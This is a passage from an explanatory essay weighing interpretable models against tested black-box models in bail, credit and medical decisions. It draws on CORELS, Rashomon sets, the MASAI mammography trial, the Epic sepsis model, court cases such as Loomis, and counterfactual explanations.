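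The company also suffers little when a prediction is wrong. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in an overcomplicated score, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as good for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin compares such companies to the rating agencies that profited from rating mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis while other people bore the risk.

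The comparison is not quite exact, because a company known for bad predictions can lose customers, but only if they can recognise a bad prediction. People can see ash on a car, whereas a court that detains someone because of a high score never learns whether that person would have committed a crime.

Companies can argue that nobody would have paid for the research without secrecy. Rudin and colleagues grant that COMPAS took years of painstaking work and that protecting such an investment seems reasonable. But programs can now produce equally accurate models from data, and academics have always been willing to work on problems like criminal justice without owning the result. This is a good answer for recidivism, where the records are public and the models are simple, but a weaker one where the data are expensive to collect.

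### How CORELS searches for a list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Interpretable models are usually fitted by minimizing the error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.005, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34% of cases has a total of 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. Adding a fourth rule that reduces the errors to 33.7% raises the total to 0.337 + 0.02 = 0.357, so the shorter list is chosen.

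The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. Order matters because the first rule that fits a case decides it. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 970,000 ordered lists of three, 9 billion lists of five and 6 × 10¹⁹ lists of ten. Older programs avoid searching them all by adding whichever rule looks best at each step. This is fast, but it can miss rules that work well only in combination, and Rudin says such programs may use 200 conditions where five would do.

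CORELS instead rules out many lists at once. Later rules apply only to cases that no earlier rule has decided, so they cannot correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.355, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of cases. The penalty for two rules raises that list's total to at least 0.36, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with these two rules without examining it. It can also discard any list with a rule that decides less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule cannot reduce the error by as much as its penalty adds to the total.

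On the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute. It becomes much slower when the penalty for each added rule, λ, is small. On data about New York police stops, with 46 candidate conditions, it took under a second at λ = 0.04 and about 27 minutes at λ = 0.0025. Most of that time goes into proving that no better list exists. If even the best list is inaccurate, the proof lets the developer attribute the inaccuracy to the limits of short lists of these conditions rather than to the search. But the proof covers only the training data and the conditions that the developer supplied.

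### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

The two lists disagree about Daniel, although they are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in a class for which

error of *f* ≤ error of the best model + θ,

where θ is a small margin. If the best decision tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies 31% or fewer.

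Such sets can be large and varied. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) displays a set of 1,365 short decision trees for the COMPAS data. It also compares loan-default models that perform about equally well but rely on different information. One model, made of many decision trees, depends most on an outside risk estimate, while a logistic regression depends most on how much of their available credit borrowers are using.

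Rudin argues that simple models do so well because, when there are many different good models, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin attributes the existence of many good models largely to noise in the outcomes. Outcomes are noisy if people with identical records can end up differently, for example because one of them happens to find a job.

Noise in the outcomes helps simple models by shrinking the difference in error rate between them and complex ones. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 6.5%, so that the simple one falls outside a margin of one percentage point. Then suppose chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. Some correct predictions become wrong and some wrong ones become correct, so an error rate *e* becomes 0.2 + 0.6*e*. The complex model is then wrong in 23% of cases and the simple one in 23.9%, which is within the margin. Test results also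 vary more by chance. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the complex model's measured error rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the remaining 0.9-point difference between the models.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes performance on the training data a less reliable guide to performance on new cases, particularly for complex models, which can fit the noise. A careful analyst notices this when testing on unseen data and switches to a simpler class, such as trees with fewer levels. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of all models is close to the best, because each added level creates far more bad trees than good ones. They found this pattern in 19 datasets. When they added random errors to the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number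 of good trees rose on average. They proved the link between noise and large Rashomon sets for some special cases, but acknowledge that the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

The next step is to show that a large set of good models contains a simple one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. With 500 simple models, the chance that at least one is good is over 99% if 1% of the complex models are good, but only about 5% if 0.01% are.

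Real simple models are not a random sample, so the general argument needs two assumptions. Every good complex model must have a simple model that gives nearly the same outputs, and small changes in a model's outputs must cause only small changes in its measured error. Models can be treated as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the Rashomon set is wide enough to hold several separate balls of a certain radius, each ball contains a simple, accurate model. The argument fails if the simple models are all in one corner of the space, far from the good ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, but they suggest an indirect sign. If several quite different methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model.

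The theory gives developers a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Even a mathematically simple model may not be one that a judge or loan officer can read.

### Images and language

Rudin's 2025 paper limits the theory to noisy problems. The correct label for a photograph of a chair involves almost no chance, because the chair is always there. Rudin puts image recognition and language processing in this low-noise category and agrees that very complex neural networks dominate both. The theory gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them on these tasks.

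Interpretable models may still be possible for images. Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training pictures. The networks use these comparisons to reach the classification, rather than adding them afterwards as an explanation, and they were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. But this evidence comes from particular systems, and developers would have to show that the approach is as accurate for tumours or fractures.

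Some high-stakes tasks combine both kinds of problem. When a lender asks a language model to predict default from an applicant's letters and bank statements, the outcome is noisy, but the input is text. Noise favours simple models, but there may be no simple model of raw text that predicts nearly as well as the complex ones. The lender could use the language model only to extract facts such as income and missed payments, then check them and enter them into a points table. People could then see how the facts were weighed, but the language model's reading of the documents would still be opaque.

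### Two proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising. To preserve the incentive for research, a public body or charity could pay the developer a lump sum and release the model to everyone. Rudin expects the rule to exclude proprietary recidivism scores and possibly credit scores, but warns that it could drive companies out of useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. Northpointe could probably comply by publishing its formula, which would make COMPAS interpretable, but courts would still have to fill in 137 items correctly.

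The weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Northpointe would have had to tell Broward County that a free list of rules did as well as its product, and the county could then have decided whether to keep paying. Companies would also have to try interpretable methods, which many might otherwise never do.

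By 2024, Rudin and colleagues wanted interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allowed exceptions where a black box is perfectly accurate, where nobody needs a reason for the output, or where building an interpretable model is impractical. The last exception could cover many image and language systems.

### Cost, definitions and fair comparisons

One objection is that interpretable models are expensive to build. Rudin agrees that they take more computation and more knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. The computation, at least, no longer takes long. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that one program found a decision tree for credit data in about eight seconds, with accuracy close to that of the best black boxes.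 People still have to define the inputs, spot the flaws and try again. A state that sets bail for thousands of people a year can easily justify this work, but a small employer cannot and would depend on someone else to publish a suitable model.

Rudin also says that "interpretable" can have no single definition, and applies it to short rule lists, additive models and even some neural networks. Under a ban, companies would have an incentive to stretch the term. Rudin describes a model that refuses loans for any of several hundred reasons, each one or two conditions long. The model is readable for an applicant, who needs to see only the reason that applied to her, but an auditor would have to read all of them. Rudin's 2025 paper uses a stricter standard, that a model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Regulators could set a standard for each use, for example that a defence lawyer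 must be able to recalculate a bail score by hand. This would settle what "interpretable" means for scores calculated from tables of data, but it is hard to think of a similar standard for models that analyse images.

The hardest question is who decides whether two models are equally accurate, and Rudin does not say. The judgment depends on the margin allowed, since a difference of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong predictions for every 100,000 defendants. It also depends on the measure, because a rule list can match a risk score on yes-or-no accuracy and still be worse at identifying the most dangerous tenth of defendants. Finally, it depends on how much effort went into each model. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly, which makes their own look better than it is. A company that had to report the accuracy of interpretable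 alternatives would have an even stronger incentive to tune those alternatives poorly.

Regulators could reduce the problem by keeping a set of test cases and letting anyone submit a model. Something similar happened with COMPAS after ProPublica published the scores and outcomes, because outside researchers could then try to match the score, and did. This is much harder with credit scores because the companies own the records. SCHUFA could compare its old score with its new points table on the same customers, but outsiders without its data could not check the result or build a better table.

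## The case for trusting tested performance without understanding

Testing two models on the same cases can show which predicts better. Some philosophers think such evidence is also what justifies relying on a model, whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments had a convincing explanation but did serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent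 cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A early because the people taking them got more lung cancer and died more often.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as in much of medicine, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible explanation. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the theory of structures is fairly complete, but a doctor choosing a drug for an elderly patient with three diseases often relies on experience she could not put into words. If a hospital rejected the more accurate of two diagnostic models merely because nobody could understand how it worked, the hospital would miss diseases it could have found.

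London wants regulators to limit each model to particular tasks, just as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers would first test the model on data from several places, then compare it with current care in a trial that follows new patients. Hospitals would keep checking the model after the trial.

One of London's examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than average. These patients were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, it would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Critics of black boxes often cite this case, but London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under present care. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care.

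This is right, but someone has to notice that the questions differ. A test on past records would not have revealed the problem, because the same hospitals had treated those patients too. A trial of the new policy would have revealed it, but only after some patients had died. A doctor reading the model could have spotted the strange figure for asthma before anyone was harmed.

### When an opaque process counts as reliable

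In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a more general version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism, for scientists who use computer simulations. A simulation can run far more steps than a person could check, but Durán and Formanek argue that scientists still have good reason to believe the result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

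Durán and Formanek discuss four sources of evidence for a program's reliability, all outside the calculation itself. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and with measurements. They can vary the model's assumptions to see whether the result holds. They can use methods with a record of success and avoid those that have failed. Experts can also judge whether the method suits the problem.

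*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses meets these conditions, doctors have good reason to believe that a dose is right, even without following the calculation. But a justified belief does not settle what to do. Two doctors may both accept a reliable program's prediction that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, yet disagree about which risk to take. One would give antibiotics at once, and the other would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

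Being right "most of the time" is a weak standard for predicting rare events. If 4% of patients develop an infection, a program that always predicts "no infection" is right 96% of the time but useless, because it misses every infection. The definition therefore needs to include the rate of each kind of error and the highest acceptable rate for each.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second program does not remove the need for trust, because doctors would then have to trust the second program. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a three-rule list, which needs no second program. In a footnote they call COMPAS "highly accurate", although its predictions were correct for only two thirds of the defendants in Broward County.

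In the later *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says that even an excellent test result may not be enough. He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell convicted or wanted people from others by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photos. When the developers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that its results could justify calling anyone a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. He argues that a reliable method must also fit with the relevant science and survive other researchers' scrutiny.

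This requirement fits poorly with London's examples, since aspirin worked for decades without a theory to explain it. But London too could reject the face network, for the simpler reason that the test showed only that it could separate two sets of photos. Nobody had tested whether it could pick out offenders among new people photographed in the same way.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out another difference from aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change, sometimes through unannounced updates. The world can also change while a model stays the same. The paper's example is a program that learns to predict severe cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the program may keep recommending surgery for people who no longer need it. Such overtreatment is hard to see, because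 a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials can reveal it.

### Are judges and doctors any easier to inspect?

If opacity alone disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify human judges too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer may form an opinion within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. In an experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photo. Most did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected.

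Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think it should resemble the reasons people give one another, such as "your income is too low for this loan". People don't expect a judge to explain a ruling by describing her brain cells. Zerilli and colleagues object to a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was somewhat less accurate. They also think that bias is often easier to correct in a machine than in a person. Adding more Asian faces to the training data can improve a passport system that rejects Asian applicants' photos, whereas evidence often fails to change a prejudiced official's mind.

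Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that their opacity is as worrying as that of AI models. Human minds are much alike and change slowly, so people know roughly how other people go wrong. Models learn from different data, for different purposes, and can fail in ways nobody has seen before. A tired radiologist may overlook a faint shadow on a lung, but would be unlikely to diagnose pneumonia from the label in the corner of the image, as a model might.

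People can also question a human decision-maker and hold her responsible. A lawyer can ask a judge whether she considered the defendant's new job, and an appeal court can overturn her decision. People expect a judge who gives a reason to stand by it in the next similar case. Follow-ups to the experiment with faces suggest that even a mistaken reason can influence later choices, because people who had defended the swapped photo tended to choose that face again. By contrast, a post-hoc explanation of a neural network's decision does not change how the network treats the next applicant.

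A flawed model repeats its mistake in every court that uses it, whereas a prejudiced judge affects only her own cases and may be exposed by a comparison with her colleagues. But models are easier to test than people, which is an advantage if someone runs the tests. A tester can run a model on a thousand invented defendants who differ only in age, which would be impractical with a judge, and one correction can repair every copy.

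### The mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that an opaque model can be useful in a high-stakes decision. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

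Radiologists using the AI-supported procedure did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (338, compared with 262 in the other group), according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial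 therefore did not establish the 12% reduction reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). It did narrowly rule out a 20% rise, which was the researchers' planned test for calling the new procedure no worse than the old one.

In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but that difference probably overstates the benefit. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 later, called interval cancers) and 355 in the other (262 and 93). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light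 within the two years. Some of these women may live longer because doctors treated them early, and others may have had treatment they never needed. The randomised comparison made this question visible, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited and how many were treated unnecessarily.

The trial supports a procedure in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Radiologists could look at a marked area and decide for themselves whether it was a tumour, whereas a judge who receives a risk score has no image to check.

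### Bail and the missing outcomes

The best-known comparison of a model with judges is a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used the records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City. State law required judges there to base bail decisions on whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a large collection of decision trees to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

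"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that New York City could use a model that predicts which defendants will miss court to reduce missed court dates by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or to jail up to 42% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

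Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers based these estimates on the assumption that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But judges also see defendants in person. Suppose two men have identical records and a judge jails one because he said he would leave the country. The assumption gives both men the same risk, so it makes the model look better than it is.

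The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases without regard to the judge's leniency, both kinds of judge see similar defendants on average. The researchers know how the 90 people released by the lenient judges behaved, so they can have the model choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. In the real data, the model chose better than the strict judges did. This comparison does not require guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it shows only that the model is good at choosing additional people to detain. It does not test the model on defendants whom even lenient judges would jail.

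Being able to read the model would not solve this problem, because a three-rule list would be fitted to the same records, which lack those outcomes. A court could get them only by releasing some defendants on the model's advice and recording what they did. Kleinberg and colleagues only simulated the decisions. They also did not show that the task needed a black box, and an interpretable model might have achieved much of the same gain.

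### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells hospitals patient-record software and predictive models that run inside it. One model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan test on about 38,000 hospital stays, published in 2021, found an AUC of only 0.63. The model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined this study with two others and found an average AUC of 0.65.

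The first version was a fairly simple model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression, the method SCHUFA used for its older scores. The paper suggests several reasons for the model's poor results. One is that it used antibiotics as a predictor, although a patient on antibiotics usually has a doctor who already suspects an infection. Another is that researchers had compared the model's scores with labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis.

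A doctor who saw a list of the inputs could have questioned the antibiotics within minutes, even without knowing the weights. Better testing could also have caught both faults, if the testers had used clinical criteria and counted only warnings that came before the doctors acted. Here, disclosure would have been quicker and cheaper than a study of 38,000 hospital stays.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is a collection of decision trees that a hospital can adjust to its own past records. It is harder to read than the first, and it predicts better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions side by side on 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems:

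| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | logistic regression | boosted decision trees |
| AUC according to Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correct alerts, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The improvement shows that a less readable model can be the better choice, but the added complexity may not have caused the improvement. Epic also addressed the earlier methodological problems and adjusted the new version to each site.

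Even with a good AUC, most alerts are false, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan data, 41 developed sepsis. The second version flagged about 25 of them, but also about 163 of the other 959, so 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

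The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%. A hospital estimating how many patients the alerts will help should use the lower figure, though not all the added misses reflect a flaw in the model, since there was little time to predict them. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether the alerts save lives.

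### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

The X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

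This was because the networks could detect where an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH, so a program that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. Signs of a portable scanner gave further clues.

The test in Indiana showed that the first result was too good, without anyone having to examine how the network worked. To find the cause, however, the researchers had to examine which parts of the images influenced the output. An outside test can also miss this kind of shortcut if it works at the new hospital too. If Indiana had also used portable machines for its sickest patients, the shortcut would still have helped there, and the network could then have failed at the next hospital.

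### The tests this view requires, and how rare they are

Test results can replace understanding only if someone other than the seller tests the version that people will use, on cases like theirs and against an outcome that matters to them. For a diagnosis, it may be enough to compare the output with what doctors later find. When a model changes how people are treated, its accuracy on old records cannot show whether they end up better off. Finding that out requires comparing decisions made with and without the model, preferably with cases assigned at random, as in the MASAI trial.

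Few commercial systems have had such a test. When MASAI reported its final results, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have done so, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A 2025 review by Lin and colleagues examined the US Food and Drug Administration's public summaries for 691 medical devices that use AI. Only six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, 53 reported data from a prospective study, and nearly half gave no study design. The summaries may have left out some trials, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device would have to look for those elsewhere.

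Simpler outside tests are more common, but often come late. Patel and colleagues found 22 independent studies of Epic's models. The model that warns when patients are getting worse did about as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. Three others did worse than reported, including one that predicts the risk of death, at 0.76 against 0.89. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model, but the first independent test of it at several health systems did not come out until February 2026. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, which leaves hospitals to do much of the work of checking that it is reliable.

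## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

A test shows how often a model is right across thousands of cases, but a rejected loan applicant cannot tell from that figure whether the model was wrong about her. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore hold that institutions owe people reasons for decisions about them, however accurate the model is on average.

### Planning and contesting

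In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives dealing with more powerful institutions that they cannot avoid, such as banks, employers and welfare offices. They can protect their interests only if they know roughly how these institutions decide. A loan applicant who knows what the lender looks for can prepare before she applies, and if she is refused and knows why, she can point out a mistake or complain about a bad rule to the people responsible for it.

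One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To challenge the rejections, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same test result might have had none.

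Some critics object that a right to explanation demands more openness than companies, public bodies or even scientists normally provide. Zerilli and colleagues made a similar complaint about double standards. Other critics doubt that ordinary people could use an explanation of a statistical model. Vredenburgh answers that experts can help them, as a lawyer helps a defendant. That is a good answer for people who can find and afford such an expert, but someone applying for a €10 phone contract is unlikely to do so.

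### An accurate system that gives no reasons

Suppose a bank has a system that always predicts correctly who will repay a loan, but gives only a yes or no. The bank refuses Omar, who really would default, so the half of Vredenburgh's argument about correcting mistakes does not apply to him. He still needs reasons to decide what to do next, which is the other half of the argument. The system's accuracy does not help him choose whether to pay off his credit card, look for a better job or give up on buying a house.

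However, he could plan without knowing how the system works if the bank's website had a calculator that accurately showed when he would qualify. To plan, people need usable information about what the institution will do, but they don't need an explanation of the model.

An institution should also not act on some predictions even when they are correct. An employer might have a system that predicts perfectly which applicants will take parental leave. Rejecting those applicants would still be wrong, and in many countries illegal. Applicants can object to such a criterion only if they find out about it. This is the best reason to think that accuracy is not enough, and it is strongest where the institution's interests conflict with the person's. A patient who wants to know whether a lump is cancer loses much less if a perfectly accurate scanner gives no reasons.

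Real systems also make mistakes, and reasons may help people get them corrected. Suppose a bank can use a model that provides no reasons and wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants, or a slightly less accurate one that provides usable reasons and wrongly refuses 600. If more than 100 of those 600 have their refusals overturned, the second model leaves fewer people wrongly refused. This works only if people appeal and the bank can tell good appeals from bad ones.

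### Secret scores in American courts

The lawyer Danielle Citron made a related argument about governments in "Technological Due Process" (2008). The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means telling her the grounds and giving her a chance to answer them. Citron argued that automation can make both the notice and the hearing useless. A letter may tell a woman that her benefits have ended without naming the rule applied, and the official at her hearing may know no more than she does. In Colorado, programmers had translated at least 900 benefit rules incorrectly into code, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron wanted such systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer.

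A record of this kind would have worked well in Colorado, where the system applied written rules, but the equivalent for a neural network would be a long list of multiplications that would help nobody at a hearing.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because Northpointe kept the weights secret. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge had mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and his criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry written warnings about the secret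 weights, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin and concerns about how the scores classify minority offenders. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful, but she cannot learn from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

Teachers in Houston had more success a year later. Their school district used a program owned by the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it dismissed teachers with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores. The district would not promptly correct a score based on wrong data, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis that could change everyone else's scores.

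In May 2017 a federal court ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The court did not order SAS to reveal the program, but reasoned that if the method had to stay secret, the district should stop using it to dismiss people. It rejected a separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to use at all, because the Constitution allows governments to use fairly crude tools. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

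The two cases differ mainly in how much depended on the score. In Houston a teacher could lose her job over a low score, whereas the judge in Wisconsin said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. Judges may sincerely believe this and still be wrong about what influenced them. Due process binds only the government, so neither case helps someone a private bank has turned down.

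### What the EU court requires

European law covers private companies too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA had told OQ that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the lender lacked the information to do so.

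In February 2025, the court explained what such an account must contain in the case of the Austrian phone customer. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the judgment as requiring the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is acceptable. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

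A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The company may still be allowed to keep the information secret, but it no longer makes that decision itself. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

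### Several true answers to one refusal

The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which facts would have had to be different to change the decision. A typical one is "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified". Software can find such explanations by trying altered versions of an application until the decision changes, usually preferring versions close to the original. This method needs only black-box access to the system, and applicants can understand the result without knowing statistics.

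Suppose a lender calculates

score = income − 2 × debt − 3 if the applicant lives in the eastern district,

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Nadia earns $51,000, owes $10,000 and lives in the eastern district.

| Change to Nadia's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 − 20 − 3 = 28 | refuse |
| $1,000 less debt | 51 − 18 − 3 = 30 | approve |
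| $2,000 more income | 53 − 20 − 3 = 30 | approve |
| $500 less debt and $1,000 more income | 52 − 19 − 3 = 30 | approve |
| Home outside the eastern district | 51 − 20 = 31 | approve |

A lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant either "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" or "with $2,000 more income you would have qualified." Lenders often give the smallest change that would have led to approval, but which change is smallest depends on the measure. The change in debt is smaller in dollars, while the change in income is smaller as a percentage (4% against 10%).

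The best answer for Nadia depends on what she wants to do with it. If she wants to qualify next year, which researchers call recourse, she needs to know about something she can change. If she wants to contest the refusal, the most useful answer may be the last one in the table, especially if most people in the eastern district belong to an ethnic minority. She cannot easily act on that answer, so a program designed to give practical advice would leave it out. Huang and Grote conclude that we cannot expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes.

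They also discuss what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking, in which a company picks the true answer that suits it best. Nadia's lender could tell her about the debt and never mention the district. Listing every relevant answer would soon become impractical, because someone looking for discrimination has to test combinations of traits. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Two traits give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

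Advice on recourse can fail too, because changing one fact often changes another. If Nadia took a job that paid $2,000 more but had to borrow $1,500 for a car to get there, her score would fall to 27. The lender may also have updated its model by the time she reapplies.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Nadia might argue that someone with $1,000 less debt is so similar to her that both should get the same answer. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why this argument is weak. Even if the lender should treat the two alike, its mistake may be approving the other applicant. They prove similar results for two other popular kinds of explanation. Each can show, at most, that the model makes a mistake somewhere near Nadia's case. Most models do, so this does not show that the lender should have approved her.

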